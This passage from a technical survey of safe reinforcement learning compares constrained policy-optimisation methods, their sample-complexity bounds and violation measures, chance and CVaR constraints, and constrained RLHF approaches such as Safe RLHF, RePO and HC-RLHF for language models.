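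Ni and Kamgarpour collected such results for policy-gradient methods. The table gives five of them, grouped by what they keep safe.

| Method | What is safe | Samples needed | Extra data to halve ε | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | The average over training, up to an error of ε | ε⁻² | 4 times | Yes |
| CRPO | The average over training, up to an error of ε | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times | Yes |
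| C-NPG-PDA | The average over training | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times | No |
| RPG-PD | The final policy | ε⁻¹⁴ | 16,384 times | Yes |
| LB-SGD | Every training policy, with high probability | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times | No |

Here, "simulator" means one that can start from any state and action the algorithm chooses, which real environments seldom allow. The exponents are only a rough guide, because they leave out constants and because the methods make different assumptions about the policy.

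### When safe policies offset unsafe ones

In the two-action problem, reward and cost are both 10x and the limit is 5. If training alternates between x = 1 and x = 0, the average reward is 5, which is the best feasible reward, and the average cost is 5, which meets the limit. But the limit is met only on average, since half of the policies have a cost of 10.

Two measures of total violation over K training policies separate these cases:

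soft violation = max(0, Σₖ (D(πₖ) − d0))

hard violation = Σₖ max(0, D(πₖ) − d0).

Some researchers call hard violation "strong" violation. In the example, the soft violation after 100 policies is zero and the hard violation is 250. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that hard violation can keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero. The reverse is impossible because hard violation is never smaller than soft violation.

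The guarantees for NPG-PD and CRPO concern averages. Ding and colleagues introduced NPG-PD in 2020. It is the basic saddle-point method with the policy gradient multiplied by H⁻¹, as in CPO. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) introduced CRPO, the method from the previous section that switches between reward steps and cost steps.

C-NPG-PDA, from Bai and colleagues (2023), removes the remaining error by training on a tighter limit. If a method's average cost is at most 0.1 above its target, aiming for 2.4 keeps the average at or below 2.5. In the one-state problem, this lowers the best reward only from 5 to 4.90. Bai and colleagues describe the result as zero constraint violation, but Ni and Kamgarpour stress that the average meets the limit while individual policies can still break it.

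An average is the right measure for something like an energy budget, where the agent can make up for one day's overrun on the next, but not when harm is irreversible. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors can do permanent damage even if the system operates safely the rest of the time.

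### A safe final policy

RPG-PD, a later method from Ding and colleagues, guarantees that the last policy is safe. Plain saddle-point updates cannot do this in the two-action problem, where they oscillate forever. RPG-PD adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on the multiplier, so the objective becomes

J − λ(D − d0) + τ × (randomness of the policy) + (τ/2)λ²,

where τ is a small weight. The new terms damp the oscillation, much like the proportional term in PID control.

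They also shift the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives D − d0 = τλ. In the two-action problem, λ settles near 1, so the cost settles at about 5 + τ, just above the limit. The method therefore needs a safety margin at least as large as this excess. In their test of RPG-PD, Ni and Kamgarpour set both τ and the margin to 0.1.

The theorem for RPG-PD gives a bound of 10¹⁴ samples at ε = 0.1, before any constants. The newer *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) proves a bound with a much smaller exponent for a penalty method, whose last policy converges with about ε⁻⁶ samples. However, the agent there aims to explore as widely as possible under the constraints, not to maximise an ordinary reward.

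In small problems, researchers know almost exactly what a safe final policy costs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, and no simulator. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, their algorithm needs about

SAH³/ε² episodes,

which matches the lower bound for problems with no constraint at all. If the final policy must not exceed the limit, it needs about

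SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes,

where ζ is the slack of the safest possible policy. This also matches a known lower bound, for algorithms that have a simulator. Removing the last bit of violation therefore multiplies the data by H²/ζ². For episodes of 100 steps in which the safest policy stays 10 below the limit, that is a factor of 100. During training, their bounds cover only soft violation.

### Counting every violation

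Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, limits hard violation. It uses the same kind of regularisation as RPG-PD and adds a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns. They prove that after an initial period, the excess cost in episode t is at most

max(0, eₜ + cτₜ − mₜ),

where eₜ combines the errors from optimisation and estimation, cτₜ is the shift caused by regularisation, and mₜ is the margin. The weight τₜ shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), and the errors shrink at least about that fast. The margin follows the same schedule with a large enough constant in front, so that it eventually covers both other terms and the excess becomes zero. The total hard violation then grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes T. For the best earlier method with a guarantee for its last policy, the bound grew as T^(6/7).

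The margin also reduces reward in every episode. The total shortfall over T episodes grows as T^(5/6), so halving the average takes 64 times as many episodes.

"Near-constant" violation can still be large. The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of the initial period, and the formula for that period's length contains H⁹, where H is the number of steps per episode. For episodes of only five steps, H⁹ is about 2 million.

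The experiments used five-step episodes in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. FlexDOME kept violations close to zero, while those of two competing methods accumulated. But the researchers scaled the margin down to a hundred-thousandth of its theoretical value because the theory is too conservative. With five steps, no policy's total cost can exceed 5, yet the formula gives an initial margin above 40 even if its remaining problem-dependent constant is only 1. The experiments therefore support the idea of a shrinking margin but do not test the algorithm the theorem covers.

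Zhou and colleagues study environments with infinitely many states, where the agent must learn a small set of features that determine the transitions. The agent sometimes takes random actions to learn these features, so Zhou and colleagues distinguish the return policy, which the algorithm recommends, from the execution policy, which includes the random actions. If the probability of exploring in round k is k⁻ᵖ, the bound on the return policies' hard violation over K rounds grows as K^(1/2 + p), and exploration adds a term that grows as K^(1 − p).

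The best bound for the return policies, √K, comes from setting p = 0, so the agent never reduces its exploration. For the execution policies, Zhou and colleagues choose p = 1/8, which gives a hard violation of order K^(7/8). Halving the average violation then takes 256 times as many rounds. This bound also leaves out the steps the agent takes to reach the states where it explores. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees "do not imply per-episode safety during learning".

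### Keeping every training policy safe with a log barrier

Ni and Kamgarpour do prove that every training policy is safe, with high probability. They use LB-SGD, an algorithm by Usmanova and colleagues that follows the gradient of the log-barrier objective with weight μ. For one constraint, each update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for n trajectories, stopping each after a fixed number of steps. Use them to estimate D and the gradients of J and D.
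2. Combine the estimates into the barrier gradient.
3. Compute a low estimate α of the slack and a high estimate β of how fast the cost changes in the direction of the gradient. Both allow for sampling error.
4. Move in that direction by at most α/(2β + √(Mα)), where M is a bound on how strongly D curves. A second cap on the step size ensures that the barrier objective increases.

Moving a distance s raises the cost by at most βs + Ms²/2. At the largest distance that step 4 allows, the increase is at most α/2, so one update can use at most half of the slack.

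In the one-state problem with μ = 0.5, a single update from a = 0.3 with a fixed step size broke the limit. With LB-SGD and exact estimates, α is 1.6, β is 6 and M is 20. The first cap limits the move to 0.091 and the second to 0.059, so the agent moves to 0.359, where the cost is 1.29.

The number of trajectories, n, must grow as the policy approaches the limit, because the gradient divides by the slack, d0 − D. An error e in the estimated slack changes the weight on cost, μ/(d0 − D), by about μe/(d0 − D)². To keep that change fixed, e must shrink in proportion to (d0 − D)². Since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the tolerable error, n is proportional to 1/(d0 − D)⁴, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many trajectories.

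This also explains the total of ε⁻⁶. For the reward to come within ε of the best, μ must be about ε. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the slack then never falls below a fixed multiple of μ. Each batch therefore needs about ε⁻⁴ trajectories, and the algorithm needs about ε⁻² updates.

The proof relies on four main assumptions. One is that the first policy is feasible, with a known amount of slack. Another is that, near the limit, some small change in the parameters reduces all the nearly violated costs at once. Ni and Kamgarpour consider this trivially true with a single constraint, but two constraints can require opposite changes. In that case, the policy may come within about exp(−1/μ) of the limit, and the batch size grows as exp(4/μ), which is about 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.1.

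The other two assumptions concern the policy class. The first is that any change in the parameters that affects the policy must affect it noticeably. The usual softmax policy, which turns scores into probabilities, violates this as it becomes deterministic. A designer can prevent that by bounding the scores, but the agent must then keep some randomness even where one action is clearly best. The second is that the policy class must be rich enough to represent good policies. Any shortfall leaves an error that more data does not remove.

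### How large the batches are

The ε⁻⁶ hides some very large factors. The proof requires a batch size proportional to

μ⁻⁴ ℓ⁻⁴ᵐ (1 − γ)^(−(6 + 8m)),

where m is the number of constraints and ℓ measures how quickly the policy can move away from the limit. With one constraint and γ = 0.9, the last factor alone is 10¹⁴. Each additional constraint multiplies it by 10⁸. With μ = 0.01, the first factor adds another 10⁸. No robot could collect this much data for a single update, so in practice the theorem cannot tell an engineer how many trajectories to use.

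Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with two forbidden areas, each with its own constraint, and γ = 0.7. With μ = 0.01, the product of the factors for μ and γ is about 3 × 10¹⁹. They used 3,000 trajectories per update, which they chose after measuring how accurate the gradient was at different distances from the limit.

Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with RPG-PD and with IPO, which uses the same barrier as LB-SGD but a fixed step size. They report that all three methods stayed safe during training, but IPO and RPG-PD did so only after manual tuning of their step sizes. After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit and RPG-PD about 0.5. IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the optimal reward. LB-SGD's advantage over IPO is that it chooses its step size automatically, whereas finding a good one for IPO on a real system could involve unsafe runs.

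However, they acknowledge that estimation errors can occasionally cause any of the three methods to produce an infeasible policy. When this happened, they went back to an earlier policy, collected more samples and took a smaller step. With batches this far below the theoretical size, the method depends on recovering from infeasible policies, much like CPO and SDDPG.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the guarantee to agents that learn only from human judgements. The algorithm estimates gradients by making small random changes to the policy parameters and asking people to compare the results. These modified policies also act in the environment, so the theorem covers them as well as the main sequence of policies. The algorithm needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories, with about ε⁻² evaluators for each, or about ε⁻⁸ judgements in total.

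On a small artificial problem with three constraints, about two thirds of a saddle-point method's policies were infeasible (66.6% with little noise in the feedback and 68.9% with more), compared with none for this barrier method. But the saddle-point method came closer to the best reward.

They found the same pattern when they trained a language model to be helpful while keeping its answers harmless. The saddle-point method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were infeasible. The barrier method reached 2.74 with no infeasible policies in three runs. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers trained only eight parameters and simulated the human evaluators. With 300 updates and their batch sizes, each run used more than 150 million simulated judgements, which would be impractical to collect from people.

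### Learning a model of the environment

When there are few states and actions, an agent can instead estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, do this with an algorithm called OptPess-LP, which starts from a known policy with some slack. After each episode, it does the following:

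1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all the data so far.
2. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of each action, which is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried. This encourages exploration.
3. Add a similar amount to each estimated cost, so that with high probability, the cost of any policy under these estimates is at least its true cost.
4. If the known policy's estimated cost is now less than halfway from its true cost to the limit, choose the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. Otherwise, run the known policy again.

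With high probability, no policy in the whole of training is infeasible. (Zhou and colleagues list this result among the bounds on soft violation, but it covers each episode separately.) The total shortfall in reward over K episodes is at most of order

H³ √(S³AK) / (d0 − D(π_B)),

so a baseline with half the slack doubles the bound.

The waiting period in step 4 can be very long. Suppose an environment has 25 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, and the baseline always follows the same path and has a slack of 1. Even if the estimates of the baseline's cost are exactly right, the amount added in step 3 is about 2,510 × √(Z/N) after N episodes, where Z is a logarithmic term of around 40. This amount falls below half the slack only after about a billion episodes, and until then the agent repeats the baseline.

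The algorithm in *DOPE* (2021) also starts by running a safe baseline and uses high estimates of the cost, but it uses optimistic estimates of the transition probabilities as well as the reward. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, its bound on lost reward is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √S, which is 10 for 100 states, and its hard violation is also zero.

### Why the agent needs a safe start

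All the methods that keep every training policy safe begin with some knowledge of what is safe, and in general no algorithm can guarantee safety without it. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and one of these actions has a cost of 1 per step and the other has none, but the agent doesn't know which. With γ = 0.9, a policy that goes left with probability x has an expected discounted cost of 10x if left is harmful and 10(1 − x) if right is harmful. One of these is always at least 5, so if the limit is 2.5, every possible first policy is unsafe in at least one of the two environments, and the agent has no data yet to tell them apart. Choosing x at random doesn't help, since in one of the environments the first policy will still be unsafe with probability at least 1/2.

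The safe policy must also have slack, because otherwise trying anything new could break the limit. The amount of slack determines how much the agent can explore. If no policy can cost more than 10 and the baseline has a slack of 1, the agent can follow an untested policy in 10% of its runs, because this raises its expected cost by at most 1. As it learns more about the new policy, the agent can use that policy more often.

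Other kinds of knowledge can replace a safe policy. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) requires every state the agent visits to be safe, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. The agent knows a few safe states, how its actions move it, and how quickly safety can change from one place to another. If a rover's safety score is at least 3 above the danger threshold and can fall by at most 2 per metre, all the ground within 1.5 metres must be safe. The rover enters a new place only if it also knows a safe way back. In tests on artificial grids and real terrain data from Mars, the agent never entered an unsafe state.

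Without such knowledge, the best available guarantees allow some violation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also have an algorithm that is given the lowest achievable cost but not a policy that achieves it. The bound on its total soft violation does not depend on the number of episodes. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of hard violation, the three methods with zero violation all start with known safe actions, while the bounds for the earlier methods that start without them grow as √K.

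### Does safety during training have to cost this much?

At ε = 0.01, the sample complexities of C-NPG-PDA (ε⁻⁴) and LB-SGD (ε⁻⁶) differ by a factor of 10,000. Ni and Kamgarpour call this gap the price of safe exploration, but they ask whether it comes from the safety requirement or only from their algorithm and analysis.

The result for OptPess-LP suggests that, at least in small problems, most of the data requirement does not come from safety. The algorithm's total shortfall over K episodes grows as √K, so its average shortfall falls below ε after about ε⁻² episodes, and every policy it uses is feasible. The number of episodes also depends on S³, H⁶ and the inverse square of the slack, so it can be enormous, but the exponent of ε is the same as without the constraint. No algorithm can improve on that exponent in general, because the lower bound for unconstrained problems is already of order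 ε⁻².

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) supports this view for a different task, in which the agent explores before it knows the reward. According to its title, exploring safely requires almost no additional data.

These results do not directly carry over to LB-SGD, which learns no model and can use policies with far fewer parameters than the environment has states. Ni and Kamgarpour leave lower bounds for such methods to future work. The November 2026 extension to human feedback has the same leading term of ε⁻⁶ trajectories, so the best proven guarantees still require far more than the ε⁻² known to be necessary.

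## Is a limit on expected cost enough?

The guarantees in the previous section all concern expected cost, except in the rover example, where every state had to be safe. Suppose the cost limit is 1, and a policy incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the other 99. Its expected cost is 1, so it is feasible, as is a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run. Lagrange multipliers, Lyapunov limits and log barriers don't distinguish between these two policies because they use only expected costs.

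A limit d0 on expected cost partly restricts bad runs. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction d0/c of runs can cost c or more. With a limit of 1, at most 1% of runs can cost 100 or more, so the policy above is the worst case. An operator who could accept such a run only once in 10,000 runs would have to lower the limit to 0.01, which would also rule out a policy that costs a harmless 0.02 every time.

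Rare harm is also hard to measure. If an algorithm evaluates this policy on 30 runs, the number LBPO used, there is about a 74% chance that none will be costly and the estimated cost will be zero. Even for a policy with twice the permitted cost, which fails in 2% of runs, the estimate would be zero more than half the time.

Discounting can make even inevitable harm count for little. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only 0.66 to the discounted total, so a policy that always crashes at that step meets the limit of 1.

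### Budgets and hard constraints

The argument for a budget is that some contact or risk is tolerable. Chow and colleagues limited their robot's total collision energy instead of its collision speed at each step, because they wanted to let it brush against a wall but not ram anything. Allowing light contact makes sense, since a robot that may never touch anything might not enter a narrow corridor. But a limit on expected cost doesn't prevent ramming. A robot that hits a wall with an energy of 1,000 on one trip in ten, and otherwise touches nothing, has the same expected cost as one that brushes against walls with a total energy of 100 on every trip.

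A limit on expected cost suits harms that add up and that someone can repair or pay for, such as scratches or battery wear. Over thousands of trips by a fleet of robots, the total cost will be close to the expected total, and the operator may care only about the total.

Other harms seem to call for the hard constraints that control engineers use. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give the examples of an aircraft, for which a 99% chance of landing safely may not be enough, and a self-driving car, for which staying in its lane on average may not be enough.

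However, hard constraints can be impossible to meet. If a robot's brakes have a small chance of failing whatever the robot does, no policy can keep every run safe, and the constrained problem has no solution. Several reformulations therefore limit the probability of an unsafe run.

### Limiting the probability of a bad run

Let C be the discounted cost of a single run, so that D is the average of C. A chance constraint requires

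P(C > d0) ≤ δ,

where δ is the permitted probability of exceeding the limit. One can turn this into an ordinary CMDP by assigning a cost of 1 to every run that exceeds d0 and 0 to every other run. But if δ is 0.02, a batch of 100 runs from a policy at the limit contains only about two violations, so the estimates are very noisy, and they get noisier as δ shrinks.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* instead uses the mean and the variance σ² of the cost. For D < d0, Cantelli's inequality states that

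P(C ≥ d0) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d0 − D)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

D + σ√((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d0.

With δ = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the expected cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough. But Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance, and no bound that uses only these two numbers can be tighter.

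An intermediate option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction δ of runs. For the policy that costs 100 in 1% of runs, D is 1 and σ is 9.95. The table shows the smallest limit this policy meets under each type of constraint, with δ = 0.02.

| Type of constraint | Smallest limit the policy meets |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 0 |
| Expected cost | 1 |
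| CVaR | 50 |
| Cantelli | 70.7 |
| Every run | 100 |

One weakness of chance constraints is that they ignore the size of a violation, as the first row shows. Only 1% of runs have a nonzero cost, so the policy satisfies a 2% chance constraint at any limit, and would still satisfy it if a bad run had a cost of a million. CVaR and the Cantelli constraint do depend on the size of a violation.

To train with the Cantelli constraint, an algorithm needs the gradient of the variance. The variance depends on the square of a run's total cost, which is not a sum of separate costs for each step. The algorithm therefore records the running total y as part of the state. Without discounting, a step with cost d increases the square of the total by d² + 2yd, and the algorithm can treat this increase as the cost of the step. The resulting method, Canary, updates the policy much as CPO does.

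Canary's version of CPO's violation bound becomes infinite without discounting. The experiments did not discount costs, so the evidence for Canary's safety in that setting is empirical.

Besides the battery-powered robot, the researchers tested Canary on two tasks with δ = 0.02. The table gives the results, averaged over the second half of training. CPO here uses the cost of 0 or 1 per run, and CVaR-CPO limits the CVaR.

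| Task and method | Runs over the limit | Seeds that met the 2% requirement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal, CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal, CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal, PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake, Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake, CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake, CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake, PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

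Canary was the most reliable method overall, although CVaR-CPO matched it on PointGoal. But Canary earned much less reward than unconstrained PPO, particularly on PointGoal, where it earned about 6% as much.

Much of Canary's safety seems to come from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. On PointGoal and the battery task, every seed ended up violating the Cantelli constraint, yet most still met the 2% requirement. But assuming that costs follow a bell curve instead would have been dangerous. On the battery task, the expected cost was typically about six standard deviations below the limit. A bell curve would then predict a violation in about one run in a billion, but the actual rate was about 2 million times higher.

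In addition, Canary's estimates are less noisy than the alternatives only when the share of runs with nonzero cost exceeds δ. With δ = 0.02, Canary has a clear advantage if 20% of runs incur a cost. If only 1% do, as in the example above, almost every run in a batch has zero cost, and the variance is as hard to estimate as the violation probability.

### Keeping track of the remaining budget

A policy that depends only on the current state can't tell whether the agent has already used most of its budget. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d0 and changes according to

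zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − d(sₜ, aₜ))/γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, since a later cost uses less of the original budget. The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least 0 and a penalty of −n at every step after z becomes negative. The constraint is now part of the environment and the reward, so any standard algorithm can train the agent.

If n were infinite, a policy with any chance of exceeding the limit would have an expected reward of minus infinity. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this version has a finite expected reward, it is also optimal among policies that stay within the limit with probability 1. In practice n is finite, so the agent may still accept a small risk of exceeding the limit in exchange for a large enough reward.

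The two-action problem shows how useful it can be for an agent to know its remaining budget. The best ordinary policy takes the costly action half the time, and its expected reward and expected cost are both 5, which is the cost limit. The cost of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.15, so roughly half of all runs exceed the limit. An agent that knows its remaining budget can take the costly action six times in a row, wait five steps, and take it once more. Its reward and cost are then 4.999 in every run, so it always stays within the limit and gives up only about 0.001 in expected reward.

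In more realistic problems, the stricter constraint often reduces reward. Sootla and colleagues applied the method to three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic) on a simulated pendulum, and none of the test runs exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability 1, but 100 test runs for each of five seeds can't rule out a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. In Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the budget, and the average reward was lower than with CPO or a Lagrange multiplier.

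A policy can meet a limit on average cost while its cost varies widely between runs. This happened with CPO and the Lagrangian method in a double-pendulum experiment, even though the environment was deterministic. Both learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to avoid cost from others.

Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and above increased them, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. A single policy can handle many budgets if training starts each run with a different budget. The method does not address violations during training, and the agent can learn about the penalty only by exceeding the budget.

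### Certificates that can return no policy

The remaining budget also makes it possible to calculate the probability of a violation. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, define q(s, b, h) as the probability that the agent exhausts its budget if it is in state s at step h with budget b left. For a policy that takes action a there,

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′|s, a) q(s′, b − w, h + 1),

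where the sum is over the next states s′ and w is the discounted cost of the action. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, the algorithm rounds budgets down and costs up, so rounding can only make a policy look less safe.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm estimates them from samples and uses the worst statistically plausible values at each step. Lu and Yi call the resulting upper bound on the violation probability a certificate. The same samples provide certificates for all candidate policies at once. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificates are low enough. If no certificate is low enough, it returns "UNRESOLVED" instead of a policy.

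A safe policy may still exist despite this answer, and more data might be enough to certify one. The operator can collect more samples or keep using an existing controller. Many other methods in this field always return a policy, even when the evidence for its safety is weak.

For S states and A actions, the number of samples needed is about

SA [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

up to constants and logarithms. The returned policy then satisfies the chance constraint with high probability, and its reward is within ε of the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below δ. The first term is the usual cost of learning without a constraint, and the second is the cost of certifying safety. Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound, so a chance constraint need not require much more data than an ordinary problem.

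The result depends on several strong assumptions. The agent needs a simulator that can start from any state and action, and each action must have only a small number of possible next states. The theorem also assumes a solver for the planning problem, which may be very hard to solve because averaging two policies that satisfy a chance constraint can produce one that violates it. The guarantee covers only the returned policy, because the samples come from the simulator.

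Lu and Yi tested their method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the total overload could exceed its limit with a probability of at most 15%. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy every time. They compared it with a CMDP method whose limit on expected cost was low enough to guarantee this 15% limit by Markov's inequality. The CMDP method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, although its best possible reward was only 0.2% lower. The main benefit of Lu and Yi's method in this example was therefore that it needed less data.

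They also propose a policy-gradient version that doesn't learn a model. It trains a candidate policy and then tests it on new runs, again returning "UNRESOLVED" if the test fails. With a margin ρ of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test alone takes about 74,000 runs, which is easy in many simulators but not on a robot.

### The epigraph form

If the agent must stay safe at every moment, its value function can have sudden jumps. A car with just enough room to stop before a wall may have a high value, while one slightly closer has no safe option. Neural networks approximate such jumps poorly.

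The epigraph form avoids them by asking whether the agent can earn at least a target reward z without ever becoming unsafe. Let h(s) be a function that is at most 0 in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and let R be the discounted reward from the current state s. Then define

W(s, z) = min over policies of max( largest future value of h, z − R ).

W(s, z) is at most 0 exactly when some policy stays safe and earns a reward of at least z. The best safe reward is therefore the largest z for which this holds.

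In the one-state problem, suppose a speed a is safe if a ≤ 0.5, so h = a − 0.5 and R = 10a. The policy that minimises the maximum makes the two terms equal, which gives W = (z − 5)/11. This crosses zero at z = 5, the best safe reward. If the target z is 6 instead, the minimising speed is 0.59, which is unsafe. The method therefore depends on finding the right target.

In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to several agents that act together at irregular intervals. They minimise a task cost, so their z is an upper limit on cost. They prove that the reformulated problem gives the right value, assuming the system is deterministic and its dynamics, task costs and safety function do not change abruptly.

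Earlier epigraph methods trained on random values of z and searched for the right value each time the agent acted. Wang and colleagues calculate the right value during training, so the final policy needs no search. On simulated navigation and walking tasks, their method had nearly the lowest task cost and the fewest violations in every scenario, compared with Lagrangian, trust-region and other safety methods. When they replaced the epigraph form with a collision penalty, the value estimates were so inaccurate that they had to be divided by 20 to fit on the same axis as the correct values.

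Their tests also showed that an overly ambitious target improved task performance slightly but led to far more violations, while an overly cautious one reduced both. Because neural networks estimate the reward and the future danger, the exact theory does not guarantee that the trained agents are safe, and some did violate the constraints.

### When the average runs over prompts

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A run usually consists of one prompt x and one response y, so an expected cost is an average over both prompts and responses.

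Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to combine RLHF with a CMDP. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model r(x, y) on the first set of judgements and a cost model c(x, y) on the second. The cost model learned to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee, so they instead chose to

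maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d0.

The researchers trained the model using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier that rose or fell with a moving average of the cost. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their evaluation prompts. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. In the first round, seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100 all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier. The multiplier probably doesn't explain all of the final result, because the researchers also added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model before the second and third rounds.

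*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images and keeps the learned multiplier, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.

The main criticism of limiting expected cost is that harmless responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

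The Lagrangian method makes trades like this by design. In the two-room problem, it slowed the agent in one room so that it could go faster in the other. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the costs mean. A unit of energy saved in one room makes up for a unit used in another, but an especially polite answer to one user doesn't help another who receives dangerous advice. Negative costs make the problem worse, because harmless answers then allow more harmful ones within the limit.

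Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimization (RePO), which maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ E[ max(0, c(x, y)) ],

together with the usual KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. A harmless response now has a cost of exactly 0, so it can't offset a harmful one. The average of max(0, c) is zero only if essentially every response is harmless. No policy can satisfy this constraint with slack, so Slater's condition fails and the zero-duality-gap theorem does not apply. RePO therefore treats λ as a penalty that only increases, up to a fixed maximum.

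The table compares the methods on Alpaca-7B. The first two columns of results use the same cost model that guided RePO's training. The last column uses judgements by GPT-4, mostly on different prompts.

| Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

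The results for Safe RLHF support the criticism. Its average cost was far below 0, yet the cost model classified more than 9% of its responses as harmful. RePO reduced that share by more than half and also improved the helpfulness score. But RePO didn't achieve safety on every prompt, and GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of its responses unsafe.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different problem, which is that a model may seem to meet the limit only because of a lucky sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It then trains the model under a stricter limit and tests it on the unused prompts. The model passes only if

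average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m ≤ d0,

where m is the number of test prompts and t depends on the required confidence. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 95% confidence, the average must be at least 0.52 below the limit. If the model fails, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found", much like the "UNRESOLVED" answer of Lu and Yi.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model that exceeds the limit is at most a level the user chooses, provided the test's statistical assumptions hold. They tested HC-RLHF on three small language models and report that it produced safe models with high probability. However, the guarantee concerns the average cost, so a model could pass while giving harmful answers to some prompts. It also depends on the cost model scoring harm accurately. When no model passes, the developer may go back to the original one, which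 counts as safe under the theory even though it may be more harmful than the model that failed.

A different cost would avoid the compensation problem. If harmful responses cost 1 and all others cost 0, the average cost is the share of harmful responses, and a developer could use the same test to certify that this share is below, say, 1%. This would be a chance constraint over prompts. A mildly rude answer and instructions for a weapon would still count the same, unless the developer set separate limits for different kinds of harm.

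*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, another 2026 method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response. This should make the balance easier to adjust after training, but trading reward against cost does not by itself guarantee that each answer is safe.

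### Does training itself have to be safe?

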